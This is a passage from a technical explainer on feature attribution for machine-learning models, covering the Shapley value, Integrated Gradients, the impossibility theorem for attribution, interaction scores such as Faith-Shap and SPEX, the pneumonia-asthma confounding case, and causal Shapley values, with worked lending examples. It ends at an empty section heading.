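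Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 because the output stays at 0 until both have been moved from the baseline to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. A small reduction in x₂ would not change the output, but reducing x₂ to 0 would bring the output down to 0.

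"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" favours its own method, integrated gradients, partly because it requires less computation than averaging over every order in which features can be added, as Shapley values do. Integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, whereas an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many possible orders to compute. The paper also raises the concern that adding features one at a time creates inputs unlike any the network saw in training. It acknowledges that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features.

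### The impossibility theorem

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on how the patients' survival compared. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing, for any method with two properties:

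- **Completeness.** The scores sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], where the average is over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone. (This is narrower than Shapley's axiom of the same name.)

SHAP has both. So does Integrated Gradients, under mild conditions on the model.

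The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that features vary continuously and part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about. The second, called richness, is that for every model the user has to consider possible, the user must also consider one that behaves the same way near the input and is piecewise linear further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy richness, since the common type built from ReLU units can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

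The proof is short.

1. Take a model that depends on one feature only. By linearity and completeness, that feature's score is f(x) − E[f(X)].
2. The score therefore depends on just two numbers, the output at x and the average output over the baseline.
3. Keep the model fixed near x and bend it further away. This can give the average any value, and so it can give the score any value.
4. Do this to one model that rises near x and to another that falls there, until both have the same score. Nobody can then tell them apart by the score.

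In this example with made-up numbers, three models predict an applicant's chance of approval from income alone. Baseline incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and each model follows a straight line between the incomes shown. The applicant has an income of 1.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **1 (the applicant)** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
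| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Score for income | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Income scores 0 in Models A and B, even though raising it from 1 to 2 would make approval certain under Model A and impossible under Model B. Models A and C are identical for everyone with an income below 2, but this applicant's scores differ between them because the models treat high earners differently.

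Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of tests. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide whether a model rises or falls near the input. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising a rising one. A test that catches at least 80% of falling models must therefore mislabel some rising model at least 80% of the time. A person who ignored the scores and said "falling" 80% of the time would do equally well. The same bound applies to asking whether a feature matters at all.

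The theorem is about how little a user can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP scores do. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

The models in the proof contain no interactions, either, because each is a sum of functions of single features. Ana's and Ben's scores are ambiguous because SHAP compresses joint effects into separate numbers, whereas the scores in the income example are ambiguous because they depend on how the model treats people who are nothing like the applicant. Replacing single scores with scores for groups of features would therefore help with the first problem but not the second.

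### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem does not hold for linear models. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, so dividing the score by that difference gives the coefficient, unless the difference is zero. Other knowledge about the model can also help. If a lender builds its model so that the chance of approval never falls as income rises, Model B is impossible, and we already know which direction is better without a score.

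However, the scores can be misleading even for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve. This family is too small for the theorem to cover, but with a suitable baseline, the sign of the score still disagrees with the direction of the model at x = 1 in more than a quarter of cases.

The plain gradient of the model at x is not a complete method, but it can be used to answer questions about small enough changes to x. It depends only on the model's behaviour at x, so distant inputs cannot affect it. For larger changes, it can fail too.

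### Tests on eight datasets

A worst-case theorem does not show how often real models behave badly. In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tables (wines, credit approvals, chess positions, proteins in bacteria, and the age of abalone) and three of them image collections. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the scores could predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

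SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, simpler local methods sometimes did much better, including the plain gradient and LIME, which fits a linear model to the model's outputs near the input. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

The test of direction is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because it took a high score to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. That reading fails even for linear models, where a feature with a positive coefficient has a negative score whenever its value is below average. Dividing each score by the feature's value minus its baseline would correct this in nearly linear models. The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation, since it generally did worse with the average as its baseline than with each feature's minimum, which no value can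 be below. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues read the scores this way because earlier studies had done so, and the experiment is a fair test of that practice.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. This is easy for the lending rule because there are only eight possible applicants to try.

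With continuous features, one must still assume something about the model, because it could do anything between the tested points. Bilodeau and colleagues assume a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5%, perhaps in an X-ray's watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. They calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that are sensitive to those pixels, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Assuming the same limit would not make SHAP reliable, because the proof also applies to models that obey it.

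Direct queries require access to the model. A bank's staff have it, but Ana usually does not, so she depends on whatever explanation the bank sends her.

### Replies and repairs

One defence of SHAP is that the complexity of the models causes the trouble and that SHAP is no worse than its rivals. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other cases, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction itself does not. They prove that SHAP fails to meet even this low bar for decision trees of unlimited depth, but meets it if the depth has a known limit.

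The reason is that a SHAP score depends only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant's input x. If features are continuous, a randomly chosen person almost never shares an exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can treat the people who do share one differently from everyone else, so the scores put no limit on how it treats the rest. A tree of limited depth has too few branches to make all these exceptions.

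Günther and colleagues find that gradients and counterfactual explanations also lose their value when models can be arbitrarily complex. They conclude that the field's negative results arise because explanations of single decisions are too limited a tool for such models, not because the algorithms are bad. They suggest supplementing these explanations with information about how stable or simple the model is. This makes SHAP itself less at fault, but its scores are no more useful to someone who knows only that a complex model refused them.

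*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes a similar distinction for correlated features. It presents its negative result as a limit on what any method can learn from one model, and "not a criticism of SHAP", which calculates each model's Shapley values correctly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a more constructive reply. Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a whole dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a counterexample to show that this can be a mistake even if every score is exactly zero. Their data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the output clearly varies with the first feature. But SHAP mixes values from different data points, which produces inputs that lie off the ring. They choose the outputs for those inputs so that the first feature's score is zero at every point on the ring.

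They fix this by shuffling each column of the data independently before calculating and averaging the scores, so that the average also covers the unusual combinations. They prove that a feature whose score is zero on all these combinations has no effect on the model on any of them, and that a feature with a small average score has only a small effect. The second result also holds for Kernel SHAP, however poorly it approximates the true Shapley values.

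This addresses a different question from the impossibility theorem, so the two do not conflict. In the income example, Model A gives a score of 0 to an applicant with an income of 1 and 0.5 to one with an income of 2. Averaging over many applicants would show that income matters, but the first applicant could not learn from the average whether to ask for a raise.

A method can also give up one of the two properties that the theorem requires. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness, which it calls "overly restrictive", and keeps linearity. It starts from simple functions that equal 1 inside some region and 0 outside it, because their explanations are easier to agree on. It then adds these explanations to explain more complicated models. Falling outside the theorem doesn't by itself make a method reliable, as the plain gradient shows. Without completeness, the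 scores also need not add up to the decision, a property that was the main reason for borrowing Shapley's formula.

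## Scores for groups of features

Ana's Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 don't show that her low income and high debt led to a refusal only in combination. An interaction score keeps this information by assigning one number to a group of features, as Sivill and Flach did when they gave x₂ and x₃ a single score of 2. In a larger model, any subset of the features might act together, so the scoring rule must cover every subset.

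### One term for every subset

Take the same game as before, in which v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. The economist John Harsanyi gave each subset a term for what it adds beyond the smaller subsets inside it:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T).

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. Game theorists call the resulting terms Harsanyi dividends, and mathematicians call the calculation a Möbius transform. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding up the terms for all the subsets of S gives exactly v(S).

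Compared with an applicant who has no problems, Ben has three terms that are not zero:

| Group | Term |
|---|---|
| Default | +1 |
| Income with debt | +1 |
| Income, debt and default | −1 |

These are the coefficients of LD + R − LDR, the polynomial that represented the lending rule earlier. Ben has two sufficient causes for refusal, and each adds 1. The lender can refuse him only once, so the −1 on LDR corrects the double counting.

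Deleting every term that contains a feature and adding up the rest shows what would happen without that feature. The lender would still refuse Ben without the default, because the +1 for income with debt remains. It would also refuse him without the low income, because the +1 for the default remains. Without both, no terms remain and he gets the loan.

The Shapley value divides each term equally among the features in it. Ben's default gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and his income gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. This division loses information. In the last section, Ana and Ben had identical Shapley values under different lending rules, but the terms differ between those rules.

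| Rule for refusal | Applicant | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| (L AND D) OR R | Ana | income with debt +1 |
| L OR D OR R | Ana | income +1, debt +1, income with debt −1 |
| (L AND D) OR R | Ben | default +1, income with debt +1, all three −1 |
| (L OR D) AND R | Ben | income with default +1, debt with default +1, all three −1 |

### Reading the signs

A model with many features has too many terms to list, so researchers usually calculate scores for single features and pairs only. The Shapley interaction index scores a pair by comparing its joint effect with the separate effects of its members, in the presence of each possible set T of other features:

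v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The score is a weighted average of these differences. With three features, T is either empty or contains the one remaining feature, and the two cases have equal weight.

| Ben's pair | Third problem absent | Third problem present | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| Income and default | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Debt and default | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |

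A positive score means that the factors need each other, as income and debt do, and a negative score means that they duplicate each other. Given Ben's high debt, either his low income or his default would be enough for a refusal, so having both adds nothing. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) found both signs when a model described a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball. The dog and the ball had a positive interaction, while different parts of the dog had negative ones because each part already showed that there was a dog.

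The signs depend on the output being explained, so every sign in the table would flip if the lender explained its approvals instead of its refusals. Like Shapley values, the scores also average over hypothetical applicants, so Ben's +1/2 for income and debt comes entirely from hypothetical cases in which he has no default.

### Why the axioms leave many answers

Shapley's four axioms allow only one way to divide credit among single features. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends them to groups, so the scores of single features and larger groups together must sum to the total.

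Ana's case is enough to show that the axioms no longer settle the matter. Let a be the score for her income, which by symmetry is also the score for her debt, and let b be the score for the pair. The axioms require only that

2a + b = 1.

Crediting the whole refusal to the pair satisfies this requirement. So does crediting 1/2 to each feature and nothing to the pair, which is the Shapley value. Infinitely many splits between these two also satisfy it.

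Researchers therefore add a further requirement, and the scores depend on which one they add. The Shapley interaction index follows from a rule that derives a pair's score from how one feature's score changes when the other is present. Its single-feature scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the total, so adding the scores for pairs and larger groups usually makes the sum too high or too low. The Shapley-Taylor scores do add up to the total. When the index covers only single features and pairs, each feature's own score is its effect on the baseline applicant, and the pair scores make up the rest.

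Tsai and colleagues instead choose the scores that best reproduce the model. Their method, Faith-Shap, predicts v(S) by adding the scores of all groups inside S, up to a chosen group size. The prediction must be exact when no features or all features are present, and the scores minimise a weighted squared error over every other S. They prove that only one choice of weights also satisfies the four axioms. If groups are limited to single features, the method gives the ordinary Shapley value.

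For Ben, with groups no larger than pairs, the three methods give these scores:

| | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Debt | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Default | 2/3 | 1 | 7/6 |
| Income and debt | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Income and default | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| Debt and default | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| Sum | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

A score of 7/6 looks odd for a default that can cause at most one refusal, but it makes sense as part of the set. Suppose Ben's debt became low. Faith-Shap predicts 1/6 + 7/6 − 1/2 = 5/6, which is close to the true value of 1. Its predictions are off by exactly 1/6 for each of the six combinations between no problems and all three, so rounding gives the right decision every time. Adding up the Shapley interaction scores in the same way gives 1/3, which would wrongly suggest an approval. (The two methods agree on Ben's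 pairs only because there are three features. With four or more, they generally differ.)

Tsai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task for eleven people. One person working alone produces nothing. In a group of two or more, each person contributes 1 unit, but each pair loses p units on average because the two may not cooperate. For p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used in the example. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if working together helped. For p = 0.2, the eleven people together produce nothing, and all the Shapley-Taylor scores are 0.

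This is a good argument for Faith-Shap if the scores are meant to describe how the model behaves over many combinations. Someone who wants to know what a person would achieve alone would still prefer Shapley-Taylor's answer of 0. Faith-Shap also uses the best-fit requirement in place of an extra axiom, so it is the unique answer only for people who accept that requirement.

### Finding the few groups that matter

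Computing exact interaction scores, like computing exact Shapley values, requires running the model on all 2^d subsets of d features. Limiting the size of the groups still leaves many to score, since a text of 1,000 words contains about 166 million groups of three. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier methods at about 20 features.

The SPEX method assumes that only a few groups of features matter and that each is small. It searches for these groups without listing all the candidates.

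1. SPEX describes the output as a sum of parity terms, which make up a Fourier transform. A parity term adds its value when an even number of its features are present and subtracts it when the number is odd. Small errors in the measured outputs stay small in these terms, whereas Harsanyi's formula can magnify them. The results can be converted to Harsanyi terms afterwards.
2. It masks parts of the input in a pattern that sorts all possible groups into 256 bins. The measurements reveal only the sum of the terms in each bin, but if large terms are rare, many bins contain just one. SPEX sorts the groups in three different ways.
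3. It repeats the measurements with some of the masks switched. This reverses the sign of a term if an odd number of its features were switched, so the sequence of signs identifies the group. SPEX reads the sequence with an error-correcting code from digital communications, which tolerates some wrong signs.
4. It subtracts each term it finds from the other bins. That may leave another bin with a single large term, and the process repeats until it finds no more.

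The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the input. An input with 12 to 36 features needs 21,504 runs, and one with about 1,000 to 2,000 features needs 43,008. With fewer than 15 features, trying every subset would take fewer runs.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and on 100 questions from each of two reading tests, DROP and HotpotQA. A small model, DistilBERT, classified the reviews as positive or negative, and Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the terms predict when random parts of the input are masked. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They compared SPEX with LIME, which scores only single features.

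| Task | Features | Model runs (thousands) | Terms found | R², SPEX | R², LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 16–22 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 43 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 22–28 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39–43 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 16–22 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 28–31 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

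Interactions matter for these models, although the advantage over LIME is smaller for the longest inputs. On HotpotQA texts of 32 to 63 sentences, a regression that used only single sentences and pairs did slightly better than SPEX, with an R² of 0.59 against 0.57. A random mask removes about half of the text, so R² mostly measures how well the terms predict the model's response to badly damaged inputs, and is less informative about the effect of changing a word or two.

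One of their case studies uses a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the modified one. Kang and colleagues did not test that interpretation by rewriting the puzzle. For Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX gave negative scores to many of the words in the puzzle's last sentence. When they deleted that sentence, the model's accuracy rose from 11.8% to 20.8%.

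Running a large model tens of thousands of times per explanation takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by assuming that important groups contain important subgroups. They tested this assumption on film reviews and captioned images, using SPEX to find the largest parity terms. For each large term, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the smaller group's term was also among the largest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases. Ana's refusal fits the pattern, since its parity terms for income, for debt and for the pair are all the same size.

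ProxySPEX masks the input at random, runs the model, and trains a set of decision trees to predict the results. Decision trees suit this assumption because they add one feature at a time to those already used. ProxySPEX then extracts the parity terms from the trees and keeps the largest. On film reviews and captioned images, it matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Butler and colleagues also tested it on HotpotQA and DROP. Inputs across the four tasks had between 60 and 512 features, and ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear method. For a review of 256 words, they used about 4,000 to 16,000 runs. The trees did worse on artificial functions in which groups of five features mattered but their subgroups did not.

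*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trees but calculates Shapley interaction scores directly from them, which is much faster. Its method, ProxySHAP, can also estimate the trees' errors and add a correction. On 54 datasets it had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude, and it works with more than 1,000 features. The correction helps mainly when there are fewer than 30 features. With more features, it can add more noise than it removes unless the number of runs is very large. Many of the tabular models explained in the paper were built from decision trees, which could favour ProxySHAP, but it kept its advantage on language and image models.

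### Dividing the change to a counterfactual

Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant which changes would lead to approval, and the applicant asks how much each would contribute. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses the applicant as the baseline and the approved version as the input to explain. The value v(S) is the rise in the score when only the features in S change. Harsanyi's formula then divides the total rise into the effect of each change on its own and a "pot" for each group of changes.

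Aumann-SHAP splits each pot by breaking each feature's change into small steps, treating the steps as players, and giving each feature the total Shapley value of its steps. Using only one step per feature gives an equal split. For smooth models, using many small steps gives the same shares as applying Integrated Gradients to the pot.

Belahcen and Mussard's example is the function x₁x₂² + x₃, where all three features go from 0 to 1. Together, x₁ and x₂ contribute 1, which is split between them. When both equal α, x₁x₂² grows at a rate of α² with respect to x₁ and 2α² with respect to x₂. Each feature's score is its average rate as α goes from 0 to 1, which is 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂.

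Belahcen and Mussard call this split the ground truth and the equal split biased, but their ground truth is what their own rule gives when both features change at the same speed. If one feature changed first, the pot would stay empty until the other changed, and the other would get all of it. Each feature's share can therefore range from none to all of the pot, as it can under Weitze's conditions. The method does not help with Ana either, because her problems are yes-or-no features. For such features, Belahcen and Mussard blend the outputs at the two ends, which would split her pot equally again.

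On a German credit dataset, the two rules ranked features differently for 17 of 138 applicants (12.3%). For one applicant, who needed four changes, equal splitting put credit history second and loans held elsewhere third, while small steps reversed that order. On a heart disease dataset, when a total of 0.0103 was divided among features, cholesterol received +0.0034 under equal splitting and −0.0044 under small steps. Belahcen and Mussard describe the positive score as an error that could misdirect treatment, but they had no independent answer to check it against. Both scores describe the model's prediction, not cholesterol's effect on a patient.

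### How many terms there are to read

The explanation of Ben's refusal has three terms, so anyone can read it. For larger models, an accurate list of groups may be too long to be an explanation, depending on how many interactions the model actually uses.

Ren and colleagues prove that a network has few large Harsanyi terms under three conditions. Terms for groups above a certain size are zero, the network's confidence rises on average as less of the input is masked, and masking does not reduce its confidence too sharply. With 30 features and no groups larger than five, the first condition alone cuts the number of possible nonzero terms from more than a billion to 174,436. That condition has some empirical support, since Ren and colleagues found that terms for large groups were close to zero in three language models.

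Later measurements support the result. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) reports that models had between 10.2 and 79.1 important terms per input on average, out of about 2,000 possible ones. These terms predicted the outputs with an R² of 0.997. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports that there are typically no more than about 50 important terms per input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that the top 3% to 5% of terms closely reproduce a language model's output on every masked version of a prompt.

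So the terms are few compared with the number of subsets, but a refusal letter listing 50 overlapping groups with positive and negative scores would still explain the decision very poorly. The near-perfect R² also comes from inputs divided into about ten features. On reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX needed 82 terms to reach an R² of 0.71. The number of terms depends on the notation too, because Ben's three Harsanyi terms become eight when written as parity terms. Kang and colleagues admit that reading interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues admit that interactions are harder to parse than single-feature scores. Both teams measured how well the terms predict the model's output, but not whether people understand them.

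A long list of group scores can be useful even if nobody reads it. Butler and colleagues used theirs to search for the set of features whose removal would change the output most, which takes much less computation than trying each set on the model. Removing the features they found changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by single-feature scores. Such a search produces a short list of words or sentences, which anyone with access to the model can check by masking them and running the model once more.

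## Causes in the model and causes in the world

Masking part of an input and rerunning the model shows what the model responds to, but not why the outcome happens. A correct explanation of a prediction can therefore be a badly wrong explanation of the outcome. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that aimed to admit high-risk pneumonia patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Researchers trained several models to predict each patient's probability of death. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)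 But another program, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients.

The pattern was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk.

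Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the hospital gives intensive care to every patient with asthma and to nobody else, and the risk of death is as follows.

| | Usual care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 10% | 4% |
| Asthma | 20% | 8% |

The records contain only two of these four groups, those with risks of 10% and 8%, so a model learns that asthma lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, even though asthma would double the risk if patients received equal care.

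An attribution method should give asthma a negative score here, because the asthma entry lowers the predicted risk. That score explains the prediction correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude that asthma helps people survive pneumonia when the care is the same. A causal analysis of the outcome could also give asthma a negative effect, because as long as the hospital keeps its policy, asthma gets patients into intensive care, which lowers their risk. The hospital needed to know what would happen under a different policy. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) identifies the right target as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care, which the recorded deaths did not measure.

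The researchers decided not to use the neural networks. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not find out which other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see its weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on 14,199 of the patients, with 46 features each. They trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. They suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing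 it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) criticises this repair, arguing that the model predicted something different from what its users wanted to know, and that the researchers changed the weights that looked wrong instead of pointing this out. They could not have learned the right weight from the data anyway, because none of the 46 features recorded the care a patient received after admission. Caruana (2022) accepts that the right model depends on its use. The unrepaired version suits a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under current care, but not a doctor who is choosing a treatment.

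### Two features that always agree

The pneumonia model used the asthma entry, but when features are correlated, some attribution methods also give credit to features that the model never uses. Whether a method does this depends on how it handles the features outside S when it calculates v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known.

Suppose a lender refuses every applicant with a recent default and considers nothing else. Its records also show who recently lost a job. Half of the applicants have both problems and half have neither. Let x₁ = 1 for a recent job loss, x₂ = 1 for a recent default, and f = 1 for a refusal, with each equal to 0 otherwise, so f = x₂. For an applicant with both problems, (1, 1), the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, so an explanation of this refusal has the remaining 1/2 to divide between the two features.

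Three of the four values of v are the same for every method. The value is 1/2 when nothing is known and 1 when the default is known, whether or not the job loss is also known. The methods differ only when the job loss alone is known, and there are three ways to calculate v in that case.

- **Independent changes.** Keep the job loss and draw the default entry at random from all applicants. Half of them have a default, so v is 1/2. Adding the job loss never changes v, so it scores 0 and the default scores 1/2.
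- **Conditioning on observed values.** Look only at applicants who lost a job. They all have a default, so v is 1. Whichever feature comes first raises v from 1/2 to 1, so each scores 1/4.
- **Causal changes.** Imagine making someone lose a job, and let the default respond. If job losses cause defaults, v is 1 and each feature scores 1/4. If defaults cause job losses, perhaps because employers check credit records, then causing a job loss does nothing to the default. In that case v stays at 1/2, and the scores are 0 and 1/2.

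| Treatment of the absent feature | v with only the job loss known | Job loss | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent changes | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conditioning on observed values | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, job loss causes default | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, default causes job loss | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Causal, illness causes both | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The model, the data and the applicant are the same in every row. The usual names add to the confusion. Many researchers call the first method "interventional", but it intervenes only on the model's inputs and doesn't account for how losing a job affects a person's finances.

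### The case for independent changes

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use a version of this example to argue, in four steps, that only the first method is right.

1. The question is why the algorithm produced this output, so the system to study is the algorithm, and the causes are its inputs.
2. An input is different from the fact it records. An analyst can change the job entry on an application without anyone losing a job.
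3. Changing one entry leaves the other entries alone, so they keep their usual distribution.
4. The effect of setting the inputs in S is therefore E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which is the formula for independent changes, whatever causes what in the outside world.

Conditioning gives the job loss a score of 1/4 even though the lender never looks at it, so a score above zero no longer shows that the model uses the feature. This matters for refusal letters because US lenders may cite only factors they actually considered as reasons.

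Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional averages and treated changing features independently as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition, and they warn against attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

They also tested both methods on linear models, using simulated data and motion data from smartphones, and found smaller errors with independent changes. This is weak support, because they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. For a linear model, independent changes produce exactly that score. The experiment shows how far conditional scores depart from this definition, but it gives someone who rejects the definition no reason to prefer independent changes.

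The main objection to independent changes is that they create impossible inputs. In the example, they pair a job loss with a clean credit record, a combination no applicant has. This does no harm while the model ignores the job loss. But suppose a second lender refuses only applicants who have both problems. It makes the same decision as the first lender about every applicant in the records, yet independent changes give the job loss and the default 1/4 each, instead of 0 and 1/2. The difference comes entirely from how the two lenders would treat these impossible applicants. A model that learned from these records never saw such cases, so its behaviour on them may be arbitrary.

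Conditional scores avoid this problem because they depend only on inputs that occur. But they are 1/4 and 1/4 for both lenders, so they don't show whether a lender reads the job entry. They are also harder to calculate because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, one has to estimate conditional averages over many features at once.

Independent changes seem the better choice for an auditor, because the two lenders run different rules and would decide differently as soon as somebody lost a job without defaulting. Someone studying patterns among existing borrowers has less reason to care about that difference.

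### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, reject the second step of the argument. They choose not to separate the entry from the fact, and define

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where the intervention happens in the world and the other features respond to it. Their reason is that independent changes give no credit to a root cause that works through other features, such as a genetic marker, although people often name root causes when they explain something.

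They also split each score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when the feature is set to its actual value and the distribution of the unknown features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts as a result. If job losses cause defaults, the 1/4 assigned to the job loss is entirely indirect and the 1/4 assigned to the default is entirely direct. This split answers much of Janzing and colleagues' objection, because a feature the model doesn't use always has a direct effect of zero. A lender that published only the total would still mislead people about which features it had used.

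Heskes and colleagues tried causal Shapley values on a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, which were both about 13°C and had similar predictions, 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. When the model's inputs are changed independently of each other, the two days get almost the same explanation, which is nearly all temperature. But 13°C is cold for October and warm for December. With causal Shapley values, both season and temperature get credit, and the explanations for the two days differ.

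An older variant, the asymmetric Shapley value, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If job losses cause defaults, it gives the job loss the full 1/2 and the default nothing. Heskes and colleagues think this may suit a clear sequence of events, but they show it is unstable. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present. Each feature scores 1/4 when the output is 1. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the data and the model stay the same, but the asymmetric scores change to 0 for the first feature and 1/2 for the second, while the ordinary causal scores stay at 1/4 each.

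To use causal Shapley values, an analyst needs some knowledge of the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A partial order of the features is enough. For the bicycles, Heskes and colleagues put the long-term trend first, the season second and the weather last. If features in the same group are correlated, the analyst must also assume either that they influence one another or that they share a hidden cause. Both the order and this assumption affect the scores.

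A reviewer of the causal Shapley values paper (NeurIPS 2020) asked why it makes sense to intervene on the known features at all, and thought the paper had not justified this. One answer is that the scores describe how the model's output would change if a person's circumstances changed. It is reasonable to ask this about a lender's model, but the answer still concerns only the model's prediction. Causal Shapley values would not have corrected the pneumonia model, because its predicted risk does fall when the asthma entry changes from no to yes.

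### Causal Integrated Gradients

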